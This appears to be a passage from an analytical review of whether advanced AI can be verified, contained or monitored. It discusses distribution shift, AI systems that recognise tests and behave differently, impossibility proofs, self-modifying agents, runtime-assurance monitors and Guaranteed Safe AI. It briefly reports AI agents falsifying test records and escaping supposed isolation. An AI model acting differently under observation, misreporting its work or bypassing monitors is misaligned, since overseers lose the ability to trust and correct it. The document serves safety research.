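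Part of the guarantee can still hold if the mix of inputs changes by a limited amount. If no kind of input is more than m times as common in use as it was in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most m times the rate in the tests. With a bound of 0.1% and m = 5, the failure rate in use is at most 0.5%. Justifying a value for m is difficult because it requires knowledge of the future users.

Yampolskiy argues that an advanced system could also recognise that people are observing it during a test and change its behaviour. He quotes a comparison with Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to reduce emissions only during tests. His paper does not measure how often AI models do this. The July incident does show that test records can be unreliable, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

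If a model can distinguish tests from real use, more tests of the same kind won't help, because they never include situations that the model classifies as real use. No finite value of m covers those situations, so a system could pass three million such tests and still fail the first time somebody used it.

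## Agents that outsmart their observer or rewrite themselves

A system that can tell a test from real use has an advantage over its testers. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy argues that people could not predict a superintelligence even if it hid nothing from them. His proof relies only on the definition of a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and uses no theory of computation.

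### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predict it would do.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict a superintelligence's decisions.

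The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision correctly. The proof therefore shows that some predictions will fail, but nearly all could still be right. Suppose someone predicts each move of a chess program with 95% accuracy. If the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row is about 13%. One wrong move can lose a game, so this person would still play much worse than the program.

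Step 3 also doesn't account for tools. A person can predict the moves of a chess program that makes no random choices by running a copy of it, but few people would call that person as good at chess as the program. If they aren't as good, step 3 is false. If we count the copy as part of their ability, step 3 is true, but the contradiction disappears because the definition compares the superintelligence with people who have no such copy. So the proof covers, at most, people who predict without a machine's help.

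It also concerns exact decisions, and people can sometimes describe a decision correctly without being able to name it. Suppose a system has to find the prime factors of 8,051. We can predict beforehand that the answer will be a pair of numbers whose product is 8,051, and we can check the answer, 83 and 97, by multiplying. Finding the factors of a 600-digit number may be beyond anyone's ability, but a computer can quickly check proposed factors. If the system's owner releases only answers that pass, every released answer is certain to be correct, even though nobody predicted it. But many decisions have no such check. For example, no quick calculation shows whether an economic policy will work.

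### Vinge's principle

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives a more careful version of the argument. The principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones without machine aid. It applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. Perfect play is possible in tic-tac-toe, so anyone who knows the game can predict that a superintelligence will not beat a careful child.

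As a chess program improves, observers become less sure of its next move but more sure it will win. In *Vingean reflection*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make, but they had good reason to believe it would play to win because they knew how it searched through possible continuations.

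The same applies to anyone who designs an agent more capable than themselves, including an AI that designs its successor. The designer cannot approve the agent by going through a list of its future actions. They have to establish a general statement instead:

for every action a, if the agent takes a, then a is acceptable.

Researchers who study self-improving agents call this putting the successor's actions "inside quantifiers". In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about later, far more intelligent versions of itself.

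When an agent is smarter than its designer, guarantees about outcomes therefore matter more than guarantees about actions. Such a guarantee could be based on the agent's aim. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that someone who knew the values of the first superintelligence could predict roughly what kind of world it would create. But knowing an agent's aim helps predict only what the aim mentions. A chess program that is certain to win might do so by stopping its opponent's clock, if it had the means. Yampolskiy points out that every desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, most of them unsafe. The definition of "acceptable" must therefore cover side effects as well as the goal.

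A guarantee can also rest on a limit on what any agent can do. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which chemistry is so well understood that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The counterargument is that we may fail to contain a smarter agent because it knows facts that we do not, just as people in the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth. This is a reason to doubt guarantees that depend on a complete list of the agent's options, especially in a domain as poorly understood as human psychology. It is a weaker objection to a guarantee that depends on a few well-tested laws.

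### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues base their argument on computation instead of intelligence. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and every input D describing the state of the world, whether running R on D will harm people.

The proof repeats the gatekeeper argument, using a program that runs another program in isolation and performs a harmful operation if that other program stops.

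This covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate every program on every input and that its language includes an operation that harms people. CSER objects that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. People with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation in principle, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that restricted programs would be no use against epidemics, poverty or climate change. They don't prove this, and it isn't obvious that a system must be able to run every possible program to help with an epidemic.

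The assumption that a harmful operation is available also matters, since an interpreter without access to the safe can run any program and never open it. But withholding access is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because harm to people rarely comes from a single instruction that engineers can remove. A series of ordinary emails and purchases may cause it.

Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would cause harm and let it act otherwise. A sealed box that lets nothing out would meet the first requirement, but they note that it would also give up the benefits. The theorem doesn't rule out strategies that stop every harmful action but only some harmless ones. The headline of a Max Planck Society press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, is therefore much stronger than the theorem.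 They also concede that an approximate method might get the error rate arbitrarily low, though not to zero.

Alfonseca and colleagues also explain that a problem no single algorithm can solve in general may still be solvable case by case. Their example is the busy beaver, the machine that writes the most symbols among those that have n internal states, start with a blank tape and eventually stop. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, but for any single n some algorithm can, and these algorithms must become more complex without limit as n grows. When the paper appeared, the case n = 5 was still open. The best known machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had not managed to analyse about 40 others. An online collaboration settled the case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

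By 2010, researchers knew of a six-state Turing machine that runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops, so nobody could find out whether it stops by watching it. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that a superintelligence must be even harder to analyse because it would be vastly larger. Size alone doesn't establish this, because the unresolved five-state machines were the hardest of millions, whereas engineers can choose a large program because it is easy to analyse.

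### Whether safety survives a rewrite

A system that can change its own code may not keep the design its engineers chose. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, focuses on superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself because he considers it the worst case. He reasons that a solution for this case would also work for easier ones. But an impossibility result for self-improving superintelligence doesn't rule out solutions for the easier cases.

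Gumbau Mezquita gives the most detailed treatment of self-modification. He numbers all programs and represents a rewrite by a transition operator Φ, a computable function that maps each version's number to the next version's. A system that starts as x₀ becomes x₁ = Φ(x₀), then x₂ = Φ(x₁), and so on. P is the safety property that every version should have.

His main theorem is about whether a program x and its next version Φ(x) have the same status, meaning both are safe or both are unsafe. He assumes that the next version's behaviour depends only on the present version's behaviour, and that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe and stays unsafe after a rewrite. Under these assumptions, some programs keep their status and others don't, so "keeps its status" is a non-trivial property of behaviour. By Rice's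 theorem, no algorithm can decide this property for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that even someone who knows that the present version is safe has no algorithm for deciding whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it answers every input, and Φ turns each program into one that can answer only the input 0. The next version is never safe, so someone who knows that the present version is safe can tell that the next one won't be. The theorem still holds for Φ, but only because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary present version is safe.

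The conclusion is also true for other operators. Suppose a system is safe if it answers the request "status", and each rewrite requires the next version to finish a certain job from the old version before answering anything. The next version is safe exactly when that job ends. Knowing that the old version answers "status" doesn't help determine whether the job ends, so a general method for checking the next version's safety would again solve the halting problem.

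### Generality and lasting certification

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from his theorem that an algorithm can certify a system's continued safety only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. He regards such a system as narrow rather than general.

A calculator that adds a new mathematical function every night is a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's literal claim. Its behaviour never stops changing, but if no rewrite can give it access to a locked safe, one short proof shows that no version will ever open it. His theorem doesn't apply here because the calculator's rewriting operator never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. He could reply that such a calculator isn't general, since he means systems that can rewrite themselves without restriction. In that case, lasting certification conflicts with unrestricted rewriting, but systems can still keep changing within limits. The theorem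 doesn't measure how much capability those limits would remove.

Testing each new version is a weak substitute for a proof. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence in which version t gives correct answers to questions 0 to t and wrong answers to all later ones. If the testers add one question after every rewrite, each version passes all its tests and fails on the next question. He doesn't claim that such a sequence is likely to arise by accident. A new version could also start work before its tests are complete, but the owner can prevent this by making it wait.

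### Supervisors for supervisors

If no simple checker is good enough, another AI could supervise the system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system can examine only part of its behaviour, and some harmful rewrite will affect only the part it can't examine. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, so it needs a supervisor too. Any finite chain therefore ends with a supervisor that nobody has certified. He applies this argument to several proposals for overseeing advanced AI, including debate between AI systems.

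The argument doesn't show that a supervisor must rewrite itself, even if it must be able to carry out any computation. An interpreter can carry out any computation without changing its own code. The claim about weaker supervisors depends on the assumption that they see only a fixed set of inputs and outputs. A supervisor that reads code and checks proofs can be much simpler than the system it supervises and still reach conclusions about every input. The regress is a serious problem if the supervisor has to judge the system's behaviour without proofs, as a human overseer or a smaller language model would.

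### Systems built from proven parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can determine for every possible AI whether it has a desired property. They propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations proven to have the property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This gives infinitely many systems that have the property by construction.

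A finite sequence of programs always stops if each program in it does. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so any finite stack of layers stops. Safety doesn't always carry over in this way. A program that copies a password into a file may be harmless on its own, and so may a program that publishes the file, but running the first and then the second reveals the password.

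For harmful outputs, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. Suppose a judge function J(i, o) returns "true" if the output o is acceptable for the input i. The system runs the network, applies J, and replaces any rejected output with one that passes. The system's final outputs therefore all pass J, even if nobody understands the network. The filter requires extra computation and loses some accuracy. Melo and colleagues identify writing J as the main practical difficulty.

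The guarantee can fail when the network is part of a loop. A language model produces one token at a time, and an agent program may keep calling it indefinitely. J may approve each output without ever judging their combined effect. If the agent never finishes, there may be no final result to judge. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole system to reach one of a small number of final states within a fixed number of steps. They suggest about 32, so that experts can examine each one.

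Engineers need to fix the limit in advance. If they know only that every run will end eventually, some questions about the program can still be undecidable, as with Pérez-Acle's program, which always finishes. Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty that grows with time until stopping is always the better choice. This is weaker than a counter that cuts off the run, because it works only if the system pursues the objective its designers gave it, which is part of what they want to guarantee.

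They admit that even when a system's safety can be decided in principle, the system may be unsafe and the decision may be infeasible. They propose a limit on the order of 2^80 steps, which a machine performing 10^18 steps per second would complete in two weeks. By contrast, a computer with a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 301,000 digits.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

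Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines only moves the undecidability elsewhere. He relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements that hold in every finite structure. A structure is a set of objects with relations between them, such as people of different heights and the relation "shorter than". Every finite structure of this kind has a shortest person, for example, but an infinite one need not.

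The proof represents a computation as a finite grid. One direction represents time, the other represents the machine's tape, and relations record the symbol in each cell and the machine's state. For any machine M, we can write a logical statement that describes a correct run of M from start to stop. Some finite grid fits this description exactly when M eventually stops. If M never stops, the statement "no such run exists" holds in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed all the statements that hold in every finite structure would therefore eventually confirm, for every machine that never stops, that it never does, which no algorithm can do.

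The theorem concerns all statements and finite structures of every size. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that exhaustive search gives the answer for one fixed finite system, but shows that the search may be infeasible. He compares this to chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A finite procedure would determine the best move in each, but no computer could complete it.

He argues that considering a single system isn't enough because self-modification may produce any finite configuration next. But a computer's fixed memory also holds the program's code, so a rewrite only moves the machine to another state in the same finite set. Searching every state the machine can reach, on any input, would settle whether any version ever opens the safe. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is relevant only if the hardware can grow without a fixed limit, for instance because an agent can rent more computers.

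Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. The statement about the shortest person has a proof that covers groups of every finite size, and a proof that a program never opens the safe may likewise cover computers of every size. The theorem does rule out a universal certifier for finite systems, but Melo and colleagues don't claim to have one. They need proofs only for the systems they choose to build, so the theorem doesn't refute their proposal. The stronger objection to exhaustive checking is still that it takes too long.

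### Accepting only rewrites with proofs

Exhaustive checking is unnecessary if every proposed rewrite must come with a proof that it is safe. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, makes this proposal for programs that can inspect and change themselves, and argues that it makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. In Gumbau Mezquita's notation, the system uses a new operator:

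Φ′(x) = Φ(x) if a valid proof of the safety of Φ(x) comes with the rewrite, and Φ′(x) = x otherwise.

If the first version is safe, the proof system never proves anything false, and no rewrite can alter or bypass the checker, then every version is safe. This is because each later version is either the same as the one before or proven safe. Φ′ therefore never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, so Gumbau Mezquita's theorem doesn't apply to it.

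He accepts that his theorem does not apply to a system restricted to a fixed set of permitted changes. But he argues that proof-carrying code only removes the delay between a rewrite and its certification, because there is no general guarantee that the certification will be correct. This objection would hold against a checker that had to decide every case, but a proof checker can reject any rewrite whose proof it cannot confirm.

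Requiring a safety proof for every rewrite means rejecting some safe ones. Some have no proof in the chosen formal system, and others have only proofs that are too long to find or check. This could block many safe updates to neural networks, because every round of further training changes the weights and would need a new proof. Proofs are much easier if the rewrites change only the network behind a fixed filter like the one Melo and colleagues propose. The proof then has to show only that the filter is still between the network and the outside world, although the filter guarantees only what its judge function covers.

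Letting the system replace the checker itself is more difficult. A faster checker that accepts exactly the same proofs causes no special problem, because the old proof system may be able to prove the two equivalent. But the old system cannot prove that everything it proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system of this kind can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. If it could prove that statement whenever S is the claim that some rewrite is safe, it could prove every rewrite safe, including the harmful ones.

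The people who install the checker must therefore trust its proof system for reasons that come from outside that system. To make more ambitious changes, an AI might propose a stronger proof system, in which more rewrites have proofs. The old checker could not prove that the stronger system is sound, so people would have to decide whether to accept it.

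## An unverified controller with a verified backup

Control engineers can guarantee some things about a machine even when nobody has verified the program that drives it. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a monitor checks its commands. The monitor switches to a simple, verified backup before the machine reaches a point where the backup could no longer prevent an accident. Simplex belongs to a wider family of designs called runtime assurance. The complex controller may be a neural network, an ordinary program or a person.

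Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the safeguard doesn't become harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they replace the controller. Testing the whole system instead is often impractical. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, one aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure to show this by testing alone.

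### Allowed states and recoverable states

The monitor must check that the machine's state is recoverable, meaning that the backup, starting from that state, can keep the machine within its limits forever. A state can be within the limits without being recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is allowed, but no driver could prevent the crash. The recoverable states form an invariant set under the backup, which means that a machine starting in the set never leaves it while the backup is in control.

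The switching rule follows from this. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it as a formula, which in simpler notation is

command = u if next(x, u) is recoverable, and b(x) otherwise.

Here x is the current state, u is the complex controller's command, next(x, u) is the predicted state one cycle later, and b(x) is the backup's command. This monitor checks only one command at a time, whereas Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper had to check whole programs in advance.

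### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its complex controller can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². The monitor checks the car every 0.1 s and can't predict what the controller will do between checks, so it has to allow for full acceleration until the next check.

Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which is 40 m at the present speed. If the complex controller accelerates as hard as it can for one cycle, the figures are:

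- distance covered: 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m
- new speed: 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s
- stopping distance from that speed: 20.2²/10 ≈ 40.8 m
- total distance needed: about 42.8 m

The backup must therefore take over whenever less than 42.8 m is free. With 45 m free, the complex controller stays in control. If it accelerates fully, then at the next check the car is moving at 20.2 m/s with 42.99 m free, less than the 43.65 m required at that speed. The backup then brakes and stops the car with about 2.2 m to spare.

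The same reasoning applies at every check, so a car that starts in a recoverable state never hits the obstacle. This holds even if the complex controller's commands are random or deliberately chosen to cause a crash. The calculation uses only one fact about that controller, the limit of 2 m/s², and the engine has to enforce that limit.

The extra 2.8 m beyond the stopping distance is needed because the monitor checks only ten times a second. With a hundred checks a second, it would fall to 0.28 m. If the monitor could read each command before it took effect, and the controller's command was only to hold speed, 42 m would be enough.

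### Barrier functions

A function h can describe the recoverable set by being zero on its boundary and positive inside. For the car moving forward,

h = d − v²/10,

where d is the free distance. According to Nagumo's theorem, which requires the functions involved to be reasonably smooth, the machine never leaves the set if dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. If the car's acceleration is a, then

dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5).

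Full braking (a = −5) makes this exactly zero, so it keeps the car in the set. On the boundary, any gentler braking would let the car leave it.

A control barrier function extends the condition to the inside of the set, so that the safeguard can step in gradually:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. Under this condition, h shrinks no faster than e^(−αt) and never falls below zero. For the car, the inequality becomes a ≤ 5(αh/v − 1). With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, it gives these limits:

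| Free distance | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | 5 m/s², more than the engine can produce |
| 60 m | 20 | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A filter based on this inequality leaves permitted commands unchanged and replaces any other command with the nearest permitted one. It is smoother than a switch to full braking, but it starts to restrict the controller at 68 m instead of 42.8 m. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it harsher. The inequality assumes continuous control, so a filter that acts every 0.1 s needs an extra margin.

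### Finding the recoverable set

The car's recoverable set has a simple formula, but sets for more complicated machines are hard to compute. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods scale badly and may find only a small part of the true set. The guarantee still holds for that part, but the backup takes over more often than necessary.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this problem for mobile robots. Their system builds the recoverable region while the robot is running, based on its circumstances, and can choose between several backups. It remained safe both when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the complex controller had learned by imitation.

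Another approach is for the monitor to simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and check that it stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car being parked or an aircraft flying in a circle. This requires no formula for the whole set of states from which the backup is safe. But predictions become less accurate further ahead, and a simulation that checks separate instants doesn't prove that nothing goes wrong between them.

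*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the backup needs no advance proof if the monitor checks the backup's plans during operation. When a new plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks flew groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

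### A rescue in May 2016

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in late 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft, flying at over 400 knots, fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An audible warning and three radio calls from his instructor had no effect. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

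The complex controller in this case was a person, whose behaviour nobody could have proved safe. The system only had to determine when the aircraft was about to run out of room to recover, without predicting that he would faint. One rescue shows that the design can work in a real emergency, but not how often it would fail.

### What the guarantee assumes

The car's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The table gives the speeds of a car that has just passed the check with the minimum free distance and then accelerated fully for one cycle.

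| Assumption | How it could fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors are correct | The measured distance is 5 m too long | The car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s |
| The brakes work | They lose half their force | It hits at about 14 m/s |
| The model of the road is right | A wet road allows braking at only 4 m/s² | It hits at about 9 m/s |
| Harm can be stated as a distance to the obstacle | Another car is following too closely | The car stops as intended and is hit from behind |

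The complex controller must also be unable to bypass the monitor. In a car, engineers can ensure this by how they wire the brakes. It is harder to ensure for software agents with network access, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents showed in July 2026.

A model that allows for weaker braking makes the guarantee more robust. If the engineers assume only that the brakes can achieve a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the required distance rises from 42.8 m to 53.0 m, and the guarantee covers every road where they can. But it still doesn't cover ice, and on dry roads the backup takes over about 10 m earlier than it needs to.

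A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies the rule about obstacles, but it is useless. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most such safeguards focus on collisions and similar dangers. Its framework also checks whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

### Verified parts that fail together

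A system can fail even if every part meets its specification. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby calls this emergent misbehaviour and explains that engineers may have proved every property on their list but left out one that matters. The missing property may make sense only for the whole system. "Collision", for instance, has no meaning for a brake or a steering motor on its own.

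Engineers can also overlook an interaction between parts. Suppose they have verified that the battery and brakes together can slow the car at 5 m/s², and that the battery and steering motor together can turn the wheels. If the motor draws a large current during an emergency stop, the voltage may drop and the brakes may respond late. Each part still does what the engineers verified, but the car needs more room to stop than the monitor allowed. Rushby says the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines because of such interactions.

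One of Rushby's examples is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, which involved a safeguard much like those in this section. The collision-avoidance system told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. That crew obeyed the controller, and the two aircraft collided. They could have stayed apart if both crews had followed only the system or only the controller.

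*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes contracts between components. One contract might require the brakes to deliver 5 m/s² of deceleration as long as the voltage stays above a certain level, and another might require the steering motor never to pull it below that level. Monitors check the contracts during operation. This protects only against interactions that somebody has anticipated and written into a contract.

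Rushby attributes all emergent misbehaviour to ignorance of the requirements, the parts or their interactions, and suspects that "emergence" here is "more glitter than substance". Guarantees may still be possible on this view, since people can reduce their ignorance, but he considers widespread misbehaviour of this kind inevitable as systems grow. However, he also notes in the 2013 version of his talk that the amount of safety-critical code in aircraft and spacecraft doubles every two years without the accident rate doubling too.

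### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a similar approach for advanced AI, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the car, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the limits on braking and acceleration, the specification is that d stays above zero, and the calculation above serves as the verifier.

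The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be weaker than a proof of perfect safety. For example, it might put an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model can also be incomplete, as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification, overestimating the danger if necessary.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the threats that matter most. Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies only to a model of the world, and that such models are too crude to support strong guarantees. His main example is a DNA synthesis machine that provably never produces anything dangerous. He argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, we would have to simulate an entire human body in molecular detail, using measurements that nobody can make. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares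 the required biology to a thousand years of progress.

Nora Ammann, who now directs a British research programme on this approach, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model may correctly put a temperature below 50 degrees even if it can't give the exact temperature. The ball around Lorenz's paths and the car's 53 m are guarantees of this kind. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she concedes that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond current capabilities.

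Her suggestion avoids simulating a body, but it also replaces "harmless" with "not infectious", and a DNA sequence might cause harm in some other way. In a comment on the same post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, avoids the biology by suggesting that a safety board list the permitted sequences and the machine refuse everything else. This is the strategy of the admission theorem, and engineers would have the easier task of proving that nobody can bypass the list. The board could still approve a dangerous sequence by mistake.

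Ammann also proposes monitoring whether the world behaves as the model predicts and switching to a backup if it doesn't. Every guarantee has assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them, which answers one commenter's objection that monitoring would be pointless if we had a guarantee. A more serious problem is that the warning may come too late. A monitor that compares the car's predicted and actual motion can't detect that the road is wet until the car brakes, and by then there may not be enough room to stop.

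The two sides disagree less about the scope of the approach. Ammann thinks it best suits domains that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't suit chatbots or anything that depends on what individual people do. The commenter complained that advocates discuss such closed domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. The complaint is fair against anyone who presents the approach as a complete solution, but Ammann explicitly doesn't. The same commenter called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that funded projects would test the approach.

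### What funded programmes had shown by 2026

The largest test is the programme Ammann directs, which has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* stated that success would depend on showing that the programme's gatekeeper "actually works in a safety-critical domain". Among other projects, the programme funded one at Oxford on coordinating power grids with AI. The University of Oxford (2025) hoped this project would give grid operators the confidence to adopt such methods.

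In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that AI models had improved faster than he expected. The programme therefore cancelled its £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning and put the money into mathematical tools. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the programme also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity, though the first-round projects will run to completion. Researchers on one of these, which concerns pharmaceutical supply chains, had interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

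By mid-2026, ARIA had reported no finished demonstration on a physical system, so the test that supporters proposed has not yet taken place. The lack of a demonstration doesn't show that the approach fails, since ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the change. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann's programme thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), still includes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup among its targets. The thesis also lists the unsolved practical problem of giving people good reason to believe that a proof they didn't produce describes the system in front of them.

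The clearest results so far concern software. According to Ammann's thesis, formally verified components from HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports in *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* that the company more recently used AI agents to prove some security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. The method correctly failed to verify older versions with known flaws. Such proofs can rule out certain attacks on a helicopter's computer, but they don't guarantee that the helicopter will stay in the air.
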